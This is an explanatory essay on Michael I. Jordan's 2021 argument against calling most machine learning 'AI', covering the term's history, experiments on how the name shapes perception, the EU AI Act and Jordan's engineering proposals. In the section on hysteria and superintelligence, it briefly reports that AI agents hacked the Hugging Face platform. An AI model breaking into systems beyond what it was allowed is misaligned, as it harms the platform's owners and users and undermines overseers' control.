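# Michael I. Jordan's 2021 argument to stop calling everything AI

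## What Jordan said in 2021 and where it came from

*Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says*, by Kathy Pretz, is a short magazine profile of Michael I. Jordan, an American statistician and computer scientist. IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, published it on its website on 31 March 2021. People often confuse two meanings of "artificial intelligence", or AI. Since the 1950s it has meant the aim of building machines with human-level intelligence, and it is now also the everyday name for most software that learns from data. Jordan objects that people mistake progress on this software for progress towards human-level intelligence.

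Jordan makes this argument as a researcher in the field. He earned a PhD in cognitive science at the University of California, San Diego, in 1985, taught at MIT from 1988 to 1998, and then moved to Berkeley, where he held a joint professorship in computer science and statistics. His homepage lists him at Berkeley until 2024 and, since 2023, in a research post in Paris at Inria, the French national institute for computing research. Among his best-known work is latent Dirichlet allocation, which he published with David Blei and Andrew Ng in 2003. This statistical method treats each document as a mixture of hidden topics and works out the topics from the words alone. In a newspaper archive, for example, it would tend to group "striker", "league" and "goal" without anyone having defined football. The Spanish BBVA Foundation, which awarded Jordan one of its science prizes, also credits him with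 early work on approximating calculations too large to do exactly, a technique it considers a core component of ChatGPT and similar systems.

### Machine learning, and where it stood in March 2021

Most of what Jordan would rather not call AI is machine learning, which means fitting a program's behaviour to data. A toy example covers the basic idea. Suppose someone wants a program that estimates rents, and has three flats to go on: 30 square metres at €600 a month, 50 at €940, and 70 at €1,160. The programmer supplies the form of a rule,

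rent = a + b × area,

and leaves a and b blank. The computer looks for the values that make the misses small, usually by squaring each miss and adding up the squares. Here the best values are a = 200 and b = 14. The rule then gives €620, €900 and €1,180 for the three flats, so it is out by 20, 40 and 20, and no other straight line has a smaller total of squares. For a new flat of 60 square metres it predicts €1,040. Nobody told the program that an extra square metre costs €14. On the other hand, the €1,040 comes with no error bars, meaning no stated range within which the true rent probably lies, and a rule fitted to three flats in one town may be useless in the next.

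An artificial neural network works on the same principle but has far more blanks to fill. In Lee Gomes's *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (2014), an earlier interview for IEEE Spectrum, Jordan called the "neuron" in such a network "really a cartoon". Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple curve. Statisticians had been doing this since the 1950s and called it logistic regression. Engineers stack these units in layers. During training, the computer compares the last layer's output with the right answer, then sends a correction backwards through the layers to change all the weights. This is called backpropagation, and "deep learning" usually means training networks with many layers.

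A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word. In training, it takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might follow. The word that does follow serves as the right answer, so nobody has to label the text. To write, the model produces a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats.

The most prominent such model in March 2021 was OpenAI's GPT-3. It has 175 billion adjustable numbers, according to Telekom's *Introduction to GPT-3*, compared with two in the rent rule. Six days before the profile came out, OpenAI reported in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) that more than 300 applications were using the model and that it was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Developers could set it a new task without retraining it by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, the text the model has to continue.

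The other celebrated system of that winter, DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicted the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does in the body. In *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind presented the program's second version as a solution to the 50-year-old problem of predicting that shape. Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* reported that AlphaFold had beaten around 100 other teams in CASP, an independent prediction contest that takes place every two years, and John Moult, a biologist who co-founded the contest, called the result "a big deal".

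Pretz mentions neither system in the profile.

### What kind of document the profile is

IEEE published the profile as a piece about a member. Lifeboat Foundation's *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says* (2021), a 3 April repost of the opening, still has the label "THE INSTITUTE" before the first sentence. The Institute is IEEE's publication for its members, and it reprinted the profile over two pages that September. The reprint has a box listing Jordan's employer, old university and membership grade (Fellow), and its last paragraph is about why he values IEEE. It differs slightly from the online text. Slashdot's *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says*, a discussion thread that begins with the online opening, includes a sentence the reprint lacks, about a 2016 ranking that placed Jordan first among computer scientists for influence.

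Pretz wrote the piece as a continuous article, with no questions and answers, though some people have called it an interview. *What is AI?* (2021), AIhub's recorded conversation between Jordan and the psychologist Stephen José Hanson, does so in its introduction. The article mixes what Jordan said for the profile with what he had already published, and somebody then added a headline. Jordan's new remarks, his earlier work and the headline have different dates and authors, so anyone who wants to quote "what Jordan said in 2021" has to separate them first.

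This is easier than it might be, because Pretz mostly keeps to "he says" for the one and "he writes" for the other.

In The Institute (2021), Jordan says people are confused about the meaning of AI and imagine that "some kind of intelligent thought in computers" drives the progress and competes with our own. "We don't have that," he adds, though he hears people talk as if it existed. He finds talk of AI and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people) fun, but thinks it distracts from a more pressing job: building machine-learning systems on a planetary scale that "actually work" and that deliver value without making inequities worse. A third quotation, on using ideas from economics to design learning systems, is long and stiff enough that it may have reached Pretz in writing. Pretz paraphrases Jordan in the opening lines, on how far AI systems are from replacing people in tasks that need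 reasoning and social interaction, and in the statement that machine learning is the first engineering field to centre on humans.

The material Pretz introduces with "writes" appears under the subheading "Clarifying AI" and comes from an essay Jordan published in July 2019, about a year before OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers. It includes nearly all the specific claims about reasoning: that the systems called AI involve no high-level reasoning or thought, that they do not form and pursue long-term goals, and that computers will not match people at abstract reasoning "for the foreseeable future". The reprint also repeats that forecast as a display quotation, so a reader in September 2021 could easily have thought Jordan had just said it. I would not make too much of the gap between 2019 and 2021, since Pretz's opening paraphrase has Jordan making much the same point in the present tense.

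In the profile, Jordan never tells anyone to stop calling things AI. Editors usually write magazine headlines, and this one turns his complaint about confusion into an instruction. The subheading, on why today's systems "aren't actually intelligent", is closer to the text, because Pretz reports Jordan writing that computers have not become intelligent as such.

The headline is close to Jordan's attitude, though he was far from campaigning to ban the word. In the AIhub conversation that June, Hanson asked whether it still annoyed him to hear DeepMind's protein work called AI. "YES that's not AI!" Jordan answered, and described it as "optimization and biological knowledge brought together in a good engineering way". He admired the work and thought it would last as a contribution to knowledge. He also told Hanson that he had nothing against AI as an aspiration, and that he had "lost the terminology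 battle".

In the direct quotation, Jordan describes those misled by the word "AI" only as "people". The passage from the essay, as The Institute prints it, refers to both the public and technologists. The profile doesn't mention policymakers, so it can't be cited to show that Jordan thinks the word misleads governments.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Jordan had been saying parts of this for years. When Gomes interviewed him on 3 October 2014, he mainly criticized comparisons between deep learning and the brain. He called deep learning largely a rebranding of neural networks, an idea from decades earlier, and said it was "patently false" that an understanding of how the brain works lay behind it. His best evidence was backpropagation, the field's most successful algorithm, which sends signals backwards through the network in a way that he thought brains pretty clearly do not. He granted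 that thinking about the brain had helped researchers in the 1980s imagine computers that do many things at once, but he objected to using the brain to make claims about what the field had achieved.

Jordan returned to this with Hanson in 2021, using the example of David Rumelhart, his doctoral supervisor, who had helped to develop backpropagation. Jordan said Rumelhart had reinvented mathematics that control engineers with no interest in brains worked out in the 1960s. Hanson, who had also known Rumelhart, replied that Rumelhart came at the problem from a completely different direction, and that it hardly matters if two groups invent the same thing. Jordan agreed that Rumelhart's own focus had been psychology and neuroscience. They largely agreed on the history but differed on whether a method's origin in psychology tells you anything about what the method is.

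Two other themes of the 2021 profile already appear in Gomes. Jordan compared the data analysis of the day to building thousands of bridges without any science, so that many would fall down, and said that a proper engineering discipline would take decades to develop. He also classed the singularity, the idea of a runaway acceleration in machine intelligence, with science fiction, as entertaining but no help with his work.

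As in 2021, the magazine introduced its 2014 interview with a stronger claim than Jordan makes in the text. According to the introduction, Jordan believes that computer vision is no further along than physics was when Newton sat under his apple tree. In the interview itself, Jordan said that the falling apple taught us something important about forces and that deep learning had likewise solved a certain class of vision problems, but that it would be foolish to say either had solved everything.

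The essay that Pretz drew on, "Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", first appeared on the blogging site Medium in April 2018. It spread quickly among researchers. Wright (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, shared it with readers of the Computing Community Consortium's blog in mid-May, and Hanson wrote a rebuttal titled "AI: Nope, the revolution is here and this time it is the real thing". In July 2019, the first issue of the Harvard Data Science Review republished the essay, followed by eleven invited commentaries and a rejoinder from Jordan. Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019) lists commentators including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the statisticians Emmanuel Candès, John Duchi and Chiara Sabatti, who wrote theirs together. Experts had therefore already criticized the argument by the time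 Pretz wrote the profile, which doesn't mention their criticism.

Apart from its headline, the profile contains three claims by Jordan. The first is that the name "AI" misleads the public and technologists into thinking that recent progress comes from intelligent thought in computers. The second is that the work most in need of attention is a new branch of engineering for building very large machine-learning systems that serve people well, and that imitating human thought is neither the only goal of machine learning nor the best one. The third is that existing systems recognise patterns but don't reason, and that computers will not match people at reasoning abstractly about the real world for the foreseeable future.

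## Does the name "AI" mislead people?

Jordan never set out the complaint about the name as a formal argument, but the 2018 essay and the later interviews supply the steps:

1. Researchers in the 1950s coined "artificial intelligence" for machines that would think as people do.
2. Most of what now bears the name is machine learning, which grew out of statistics, control theory and operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling).
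3. People who hear the name infer a thinking machine that competes with them.
4. That inference distorts research, public debate and policy.

Jordan concludes that people should name systems for what they do. He discusses the term's history at length, but his argument depends mostly on what people take "AI" to mean and whether that does any harm. "Computer", for example, was once a job title for a person who did sums, but that history doesn't mislead people about laptops today.

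### Where the name came from

John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 funding proposal written with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. The summer project they proposed took place in 1956. Jordan's essay misdates the term to the late 1950s. He adds that McCarthy apparently wanted to distance himself from Norbert Wiener, whose "cybernetics" studied feedback and control in animals and machines. The linguist Emily Bender gives the same explanation in the encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and calls the name a marketing term from its first use.

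McCarthy gave another explanation for the name. The blog post *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (2025) quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed him. When McCarthy and Shannon edited a book together, Shannon insisted on the title *Automata Studies* because he found anything else flashy. The papers they received were mostly narrow mathematics, with little on language or games, so McCarthy picked a name for the next project that would attract the work he wanted. Some guests at Dartmouth disliked the name and preferred "complex information processing" or "machine intelligence". The two explanations are compatible, and in both McCarthy chose the name to promote a field of research before anyone had built what it described, which is Jordan's point.

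Jordan's argument is weaker when he treats machine learning as a field that began outside AI and later acquired the label. The Dartmouth proposal conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence", and its list of topics included "neuron nets". Jordan's own *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025) credits the phrase "machine learning" to an AI researcher, Arthur Samuel, who used it in 1959.

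The two did then drift apart. According to *Between the Booms*, a historian's column in Communications of the ACM, the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability, and by the 1980s neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks. Meanwhile, a group at IBM was getting computers to transcribe speech by using a huge stock of legal documents to estimate which word tends to follow which. IBM did not think of this as AI, which supports Jordan. But the column also describes how Judea Pearl, an expert on heuristic search (a standard AI subject), brought probability into the field from within during the 1980s. It also supports Hanson on backpropagation, since Rumelhart worked in a psychology department and Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author on the famous 1986 paper, had trained in both psychology and AI. So the mathematics of machine learning came from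 several fields, including AI.

### What people hear

Jordan offers no experiment to support the claim that the name makes people imagine a thinking rival. The most direct test is *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021), which varied the name and kept everything else the same. In the first study, 397 people, most of them British, each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" or "sophisticated statistical model", and rated whatever they took it to mean on five-point scales.

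People who saw "artificial intelligence" were more likely to attribute human-like traits to it, such as intentions, than people who saw most of the other terms. They also rated it as less controllable than others rated a computer, a computer program or a robot. The choice among the ten terms explained 14% of the variation in ratings of human likeness, 14% for controllability and 18% for competence. These effects are fairly large for a change of one or two words, but some of the variation comes from differences between terms other than "AI", such as "robot" and "technical system".

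The same people then compared the system with a human at 13 tasks, on a scale from 1 (worse than a human) to 5 (better). None of the other nine terms led to significantly different ratings from "artificial intelligence", and the largest gap was 0.14 of a point. This is evidence against the idea that the name makes people imagine a rival to humans. The margin of error on each comparison is roughly a quarter of a point, so the study could have missed a small effect but probably not a big one. Ratings varied far more by task, and were 1.7 points lower for diagnosing mental illness than for identifying faces. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison may have hidden an effect, because people asked to compare a machine with a human may think of it only as "not a human", whatever it is called.

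In a second study, 622 people read a short story in which a system either assigned an employee a machine part to check or scored the employee's work at a call centre from the content and tone of phone calls. The system was given one of six names, or a human manager took its place. People trusted "artificial intelligence" less than an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model". The paper reports these as overall differences, but because of how its regression is set up, they strictly apply only to the call centre. People trusted the statistical model most for scoring calls and least for assigning maintenance jobs. In this case the name "AI" made people less trusting, although critics of hype tend to assume it makes them more so.

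All these answers date from 2021 or earlier, before most people had talked to a chatbot. Later experiments have tested human-like descriptions rather than the name. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of invented products and found that human-like wording made no overall difference to trust. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of ordinary journalism and publicity about language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", which the other version changed to "the mechanisms behind them". The 815 people in the final sample answered questions before and after reading.

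Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control to AI and expectations about jobs. When they pooled the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. A separate group of 97 people, who read articles about AI catastrophes, had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society afterwards and less faith in safety testing. One sitting was therefore long enough to change some opinions, but human-like wording had very little effect. The experiment doesn't rule out Jordan's view, though, because both versions of the language-model text kept the phrase "today's AI boom". It compares two ways of describing AI, so it can't measure the effect of the name. Hou and colleagues also allow that years of exposure to human-like wording might have effects that an hour doesn't.

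These experiments therefore support a weak form of Jordan's claim. The name "AI" makes a system sound more human-like and harder to control, but the experiments give no sign that it makes people think the system is better than they are at any particular task.

The name "AI" could also mislead people by being ambiguous. In a conference paper whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni argue that many AI terms, such as "hallucination" and "agent", have both a narrow technical meaning and a looser human-like one. They call this strategic polysemy. "AI" itself fits the pattern, since a company can use it to mean a model fitted to data while its customers imagine something like a human colleague. A survey that asks people to rate a word would not necessarily detect this ambiguity.

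### Whether the name does harm

The evidence of harm is strongest for research, where the name "AI" has long helped attract funding in some periods and lose it in others. Governments cut AI funding after critical reviews in the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973. Bender recounts that both reviews contrasted great enthusiasm with lacklustre results. After the next boom collapsed, attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, and according to Communications of the ACM, some corporate groups continued under other names. Jordan raised this problem with Hanson in 2021. People had started to call Yurii Nesterov's work on optimization and Brad Efron's work in statistics "AI", though neither had promised a thinking machine, and Jordan reasonably asked whether they would now suffer an AI winter too.

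The argument about responsibility is less convincing. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that if people say a system "decided" something, they lose sight of the company that configured, tested and released it. Hou and colleagues tested this plausible claim by asking people to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant chatbot sending a customer to a closed restaurant. Human-like wording made no detectable difference to the ranking of any of the three.

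One would expect a vague word to do the most damage in law, because courts have to decide what it covers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the name but defines it without referring to thought or resemblance to people. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition is too broad, since even the rent rule turns an input into a prediction. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that exclude some software, including basic data processing, forecasts that only repeat a historical average, and chess programs that search with hand-written rules of thumb.

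Companies near that boundary have to pay lawyers to tell them which side they are on. But they would have the same problem if the Act regulated "machine learning", because no natural boundary separates a simple statistical fit from something more. Most of the Act's heavier duties depend on a system's purpose, such as sorting job applications. Legislators kept the word Jordan dislikes and defined it by function, which is close to what he recommends.

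### Hysteria and superintelligence

Jordan made a bolder claim about public debate in an autumn 2026 interview with the French newspaper Libération (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He said of the term "AI" that "it was obvious that it would create the hysteria we're seeing now". Two events prompted the interviewer's question. That summer, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In early September, a young Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over what he saw as a threat to human existence.

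Jordan thinks the vocabulary escalates because it attracts attention. In his account, "AI" was no longer enough, so people started talking about AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, and now about superintelligence. He had already called AGI an "amped-up term" in the 2025 paper. He told Libération that there is also a financial motive, because companies about to sell shares to the public can excuse a missed target by telling shareholders they were busy saving humanity. *AI as Social Technology* makes a similar argument and traces the whole debate to the science fiction and essays Vernor Vinge wrote in the 1990s about a coming "Singularity".

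The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that the name caused the alarm. The name was already 71 years old by 2026, when the break-in at Hugging Face was new. Fear of artificial beings is also older than the name. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", dates from 1920. If McCarthy had chosen "complex information processing" instead, people would probably have attached their fear to another word.

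A more basic reply is that arguments about AI risk concern what systems can do and whether people can control them. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine that humanity could "maintain control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that keeps building better AI. Wang may be wrong, but calling these systems "applied statistics" would not change whether he is.

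Jordan also ends up disputing premises, and those objections would stand under any name. He summarises Hinton's case for superintelligence as a chain of steps, from understanding the brain to copying it in silicon and pooling what the copies learn, and says none of the steps is credible. He blames the Hugging Face incident above all on "bad engineering practices", and says chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go. Many people who worry about AI risk would agree with that. A danger can also be real even if a company exaggerates it for profit.

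On escalating vocabulary, though, a recent US order gives Jordan a strong example. In late September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that he gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Mills (2026) reported in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* that the order applies to official communications and non-statutory documents, so existing laws keep the old term. In December Trump called the new term "much more accurate", while Giella found some agencies still writing "AI". Taken literally, the order extends "super intelligence" to any software an agency used to call AI, including spam filters.

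### Naming systems for what they do

Jordan's rule works well for spam filters. A simple spam filter gives each word in a message a weight, adds up the weights, and diverts the message if the total is too high. People learn what they need to know from the name "spam filter", and adding "AI" gives them no more information, though it may raise the price. AlphaFold, which Jordan refuses to call AI, can just as easily be called a protein-structure predictor.

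A route planner also has a good plain name. It treats the map as a network of junctions, assigns a travel time to each stretch of road, and searches for the fastest route. Its history is more awkward for Jordan, because the search doesn't have to learn anything from data, and one of the standard methods, A*, came out of the AI project at SRI in California that built the robot Shakey in the 1960s. Historically, the route planner has a better claim to the name "AI" than the spam filter does, yet hardly anyone imagines that it has a mind.

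Naming systems by function suits tools with a single job, as most of the systems Jordan was discussing in 2018 had, but it works less well for the software-writing agents of 2026. An agent asked to add a payment page to a website reads the existing code, changes it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. "Code-writing program" describes this accurately, but the underlying model can also translate a contract or plan a holiday. A name general enough to cover everything the model does would be no more informative than "AI". "Next-word predictor" describes how engineers trained the model, but nobody would suspect from that name that it might break into another company's platform.

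The other proposed replacements have problems too. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested "applied statistics". According to Communications of the ACM, this describes most current systems but is quite wrong for the AI of the 1960s to the 1980s. A sober name can also affect how much people trust a system. In the experiment by Langer and colleagues, participants put the most trust in a system for judging call-centre staff by their tone of voice when it was called a "sophisticated statistical model", though this is arguably the use that most deserves suspicion. "Probabilistic automation", which Inie, Druga and colleagues propose in the title of their paper, may well have the same side effect.

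Bender goes further and declines to define AI because, she argues, the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Her objection, unlike Jordan's, is that the single name suggests one flexible machine that folds proteins, plays chess and translates, when "these are all separate systems". A face matcher and a protein predictor are indeed separate, but one large language model can now do many jobs that used to need separate programs. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, Bender and Nanna Inie ask scientists, journalists and everyone else to choose more accurate words, though they admit this may feel awkward at first.

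In March 2022, Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology announced that it would stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning", and would instead describe each technology specifically and name the companies responsible for it. This is practical for a group that writes about particular surveillance products. Dropping "machine learning" as well exposes a weak point in Jordan's position, because "learning" is as much a word for something people do as "intelligence" is. Jordan told Hanson that learning is at least easier to define. But the word that is supposed to cause the confusion remains in both of his own alternatives, "intelligence augmentation" for tools that extend what people can do and "intelligent infrastructure" for society-wide systems of data, devices and people.

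By June 2021 Jordan thought it was too late to change the terminology, and told Hanson that the word he really disliked was "autonomy", because it encourages engineers to build machines that act alone when they should communicate and cooperate. The 2025 paper has "AI" in its title and describes a music marketplace as a "collectivist AI system". It also says that markets are intelligent, and were before anyone had computers. Jordan still objects to picturing AI as a single human-like mind, but in that paper he tries to change the picture rather than the name.

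## Machine learning as a branch of engineering

Jordan's second claim is about what researchers should work on, and someone who is happy with the name "AI" can still accept it. His 2018 essay separates three aims. The original aim, human-imitative AI, is to build a machine that thinks like a person, such as a robot that could chat with its owner and learn any household job. In intelligence augmentation (IA), a tool such as a search engine extends its users' memory without having to think like them. Intelligent infrastructure (II) operates across a whole society, and Jordan's main example is a medical system that brings test results, patient records and research findings to whoever must decide.

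A product can move from one group to another. A route app on one driver's phone is intelligence augmentation (IA), but once half a city's drivers follow its advice, it is part of the transport system, and its designers have to consider how those drivers affect each other. Jordan thinks that such problems deserve the most attention and that people are building these systems without the principles they need.

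For Jordan, an engineering discipline starts with principles of analysis and design. A structural engineer, for example, can calculate before construction whether a beam will carry a floor, and if the floor collapses, an investigator can usually find the part that failed. Jordan also wants systems that work as claimed, and designers who consider human needs from the start instead of repairing the damage later. Grosz (2019), in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan’s article*, one of the eleven invited commentaries, called the need for such a discipline Jordan's most important point.

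Seven years after the essay, Jordan did not think the discipline existed yet. In his 2025 paper, he points out that chemical and electrical engineers learned to build large systems from separate modules, so that they could find and repair faults, and that the basic equations of physics guided them. AI has no such equations, and he writes, "We are winging it." The history is a little too neat, since people built useful steam engines well before anyone worked out thermodynamics.

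### The ultrasound scan

The essay's main example is an ultrasound scan that Jordan's wife had while pregnant, around 2004. A geneticist pointed to white spots around the heart of the fetus, said they were markers for Down syndrome, and put the risk at 1 in 20. Amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle, would show whether the fetus had Down syndrome, but it had about a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan traced the marker to a British study from a decade earlier and noticed that the hospital's machine had a higher resolution than the study's. He concluded that the spots were probably false positives. The couple declined the test and had a healthy daughter.

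Suppose 6,000 women hear the same advice and all have the test. The procedure causes 1 in 300 to lose the pregnancy, which is 20 women. If the risk signaled by the marker is 1 in 20, as the geneticist said, the tests find 300 affected pregnancies. If the true risk is 1 in 600, a figure invented for this example, they find 10, and the procedure causes twice as many losses as it finds cases. The doctors can do everything correctly and still get this result. They lack the provenance of the 1 in 20 figure, meaning that nobody has told them where it came from or whether it still applies to the machine they are using.

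Current American guidance supports Jordan's decision better than his explanation. According to *Modernizing reporting and communication of isolated echogenic intracardiac foci* (Oyelese, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine treats such a spot as a normal variant if the scan finds nothing else and earlier screening was negative. The spots appear in roughly 4–7% of fetuses with normal chromosomes, and a spot on its own multiplies the odds of Down syndrome by only about 1.5 to 3. Even if it tripled the odds, a woman would need a risk of about 1 in 58 before the scan to reach 1 in 20 after it. So either Jordan's wife was already at high risk or the geneticist's number was too high.

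Oyelese and colleagues, however, point to a new blood test rather than sharper machines. They write that the likelihood ratios, the factors by which the markers multiply the odds, have not changed. The blood test, which arrived in 2011 and detects over 99% of Down syndrome cases, changed the risk before the scan. After a low-risk result the remaining risk is below 1 in 10,000, and even tripled, it is less than 1 in 3,300. *Segmental aneuploidies in fetuses with isolated echogenic intracardiac focus* describes the spots as probable small deposits of calcium, so they are unlikely to be mere noise in the picture. A sharper machine might well reveal more harmless deposits, but the geneticist's report to Jordan that diagnoses had gone up when the new one arrived is only an anecdote.

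Jordan's point about provenance doesn't depend on the machine being sharper. The spots stopped mattering because a different test improved, and someone had to tell every clinic that still reported them. Many clinics still report them. Since a change in US law, patients can often read the scan report before a clinician has explained it, and reassuring them afterwards works poorly. Oyelese and colleagues cite a study of women who had learned of a similar marker, a cyst in the fetal brain. Clinicians had told 82% of them that it was probably harmless, but weeks later 62% still believed it posed some risk.

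### A crowded road and a set of error bars

A route app can fail even when all its data are up to date, because its advice changes the traffic. In another invented example, 1,000 drivers are going to an airport. The motorway takes 20 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. The back road always takes 40 minutes. If the app sends everyone to the motorway because it is empty, they all take 20 + 1,000/50 = 40 minutes. If it sent only half of them there, those 500 drivers would take 30 minutes, ten fewer than before, and the other 500 would still take 40 on the back road.

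The app could choose the 500 by lot, but it would then send some people who are about to miss a flight down the slow road. For this kind of scarcity, Jordan proposes a two-way market, in which people on both sides of an exchange make their own preferences count. Here, drivers in a hurry could pay for a place on the motorway, and the money could go to drivers willing to take the back road. Their offers would provide information about their preferences that no amount of location data contains, but would also depend on how much they can afford. A cleaner late for a shift may need the ten minutes more than a banker on the way to lunch, and still offer less. Jordan wants designers to treat social welfare as a main goal, but setting up a market doesn't by itself achieve that goal.

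Jordan's own working example is the music company United Masters, which he describes in the 2025 paper as a three-way market of musicians, listeners and brands. Machine learning matches songs to listeners and to brands that need music, and when a brand uses a song, the artist gets paid. Jordan reports that more than 1.5 million musicians have signed up, but that figure doesn't show how much most of them earn. He also discloses that he sits on the company's board and advised on the design.

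Jordan and his co-authors have tested a different design, for error bars, more thoroughly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from a common situation in science, where a model can make a huge number of cheap predictions and researchers can check only a few of them. To estimate an average, their method uses

estimate = average prediction on the unlabelled cases + average of (truth − prediction) on the labelled cases.

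"Labelled" means that someone has measured the true answer. Say a city wants the average rent of its flats. A program like the one in the rent example predicts an average of €1,000 for 10,000 flats. Inspectors then find out the true rents of 100 others, chosen at random, and the program turns out to have guessed €50 too low on average. The estimate is 1,000 + 50 = €1,050. The 95% error bars are

±1.96 × √(E²/n + P²/N),

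where E is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the program's errors, P that of its predictions, and n and N are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled flats. With E = €100 and P = €280, this comes to about ±€20. If the city ignored the program and averaged the 100 true rents, which have a standard deviation of about €300, it would get ±€59. If it trusted the 10,000 predictions alone, it would report €1,000 ± €5, which is the most precise-looking answer and the wrong one.

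The method makes no assumption about how the model works. In its basic form, it requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of the same population and the model to have been trained on other data. A hospital could use it to check a marker by following up a random sample of pregnancies scanned on its new machine.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on AlphaFold's predictions. Cells often modify a protein chemically after building it, and biologists wanted to know whether this happens more in stretches with no fixed shape. An earlier team had used AlphaFold's predictions to identify those stretches. Angelopoulos and colleagues took 10,803 data points with known answers and hid most of the answers from the analysis. AlphaFold's predictions alone gave an interval that was far too narrow and considerably overstated the association. With the correction, 316 labelled points were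 enough to establish that the association was real, compared with 799 without AlphaFold. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) also uses the predictions to choose which proteins to measure, which reduced the number of measurements needed by over 75% compared with the classical method.

Jordan still thinks AlphaFold is very accurate overall. In the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast interview *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026), he suggests that it was wrong here because such proteins are hard to crystallise and so rarely appeared in its training data. Scientists mostly ask about what nobody has studied yet, where a model tends to be least accurate. If he is right, the remedy has a practical problem too, because proteins that are hard to crystallise are also hard to sample at random. The experiment avoided this problem by using already labelled data.

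Jordan makes the same complaint about language models. According to *Michael I. Jordan on AI's Knowledge Problem*, Schrepel's notes to a podcast of 30 November 2026, he argues that the models have no error bars and that nobody tracks how old or how representative their data are. Prediction-powered inference can help if a company uses a language model to estimate, for example, what share of its complaints are about billing, but it gives no error bars for the model's answer to one person's question about a rash.

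### Would an artificial chemist help?

None of these designs began as an attempt to copy a human mind. Jordan argues more generally that success in human-imitative AI is neither sufficient nor necessary for IA and II. He uses self-driving cars to argue that it is not sufficient. Even if every car drove like a good human driver, a city would still need to coordinate them, and Jordan expects the system to look more like air traffic control than a crowd of separate drivers.

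Jordan argues that machine learning need not start by imitating human intelligence, just as chemical engineering developed without anyone first creating an artificial chemist to design the factory. He also doubts that human thought is a good model, since people reason badly about some things and did not evolve to make decisions for millions of others at once.

The argument from sufficiency seems right to me to this day in its essentials, but the argument from history was always weaker.

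Nobody could have built an artificial chemist in 1900, so the fact that nobody tried is weak evidence about whether it would have been a good plan.

Two of the 2019 commentators, Brendan McCord and the financial economist Andrew Lo, gave imitating humans a larger role than Jordan did. Writing about "artificial stupidity", Lo argued that financial markets are full of people who panic and make predictable mistakes, so anyone who designs for them needs a good model of human behaviour that includes those mistakes. Jordan's rejoinder, "Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics", moved further from the individual mind, towards markets as a form of intelligence. This only partly answers Lo, because a market designer also has to know how buyers behave. By 2025 Jordan had come closer to Lo's view. He wrote that language models already have human behaviour "baked in" through their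 training data, and he wanted researchers to combine this with the experiments of behavioural economics.

The bigger challenge to the argument came in 2026, when general models began to do chemists' work. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented language models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. One task was to design small proteins that bind to a target, as many drugs do. For the receptor IL-7Rα, the model proposed how the new protein and the receptor might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction.

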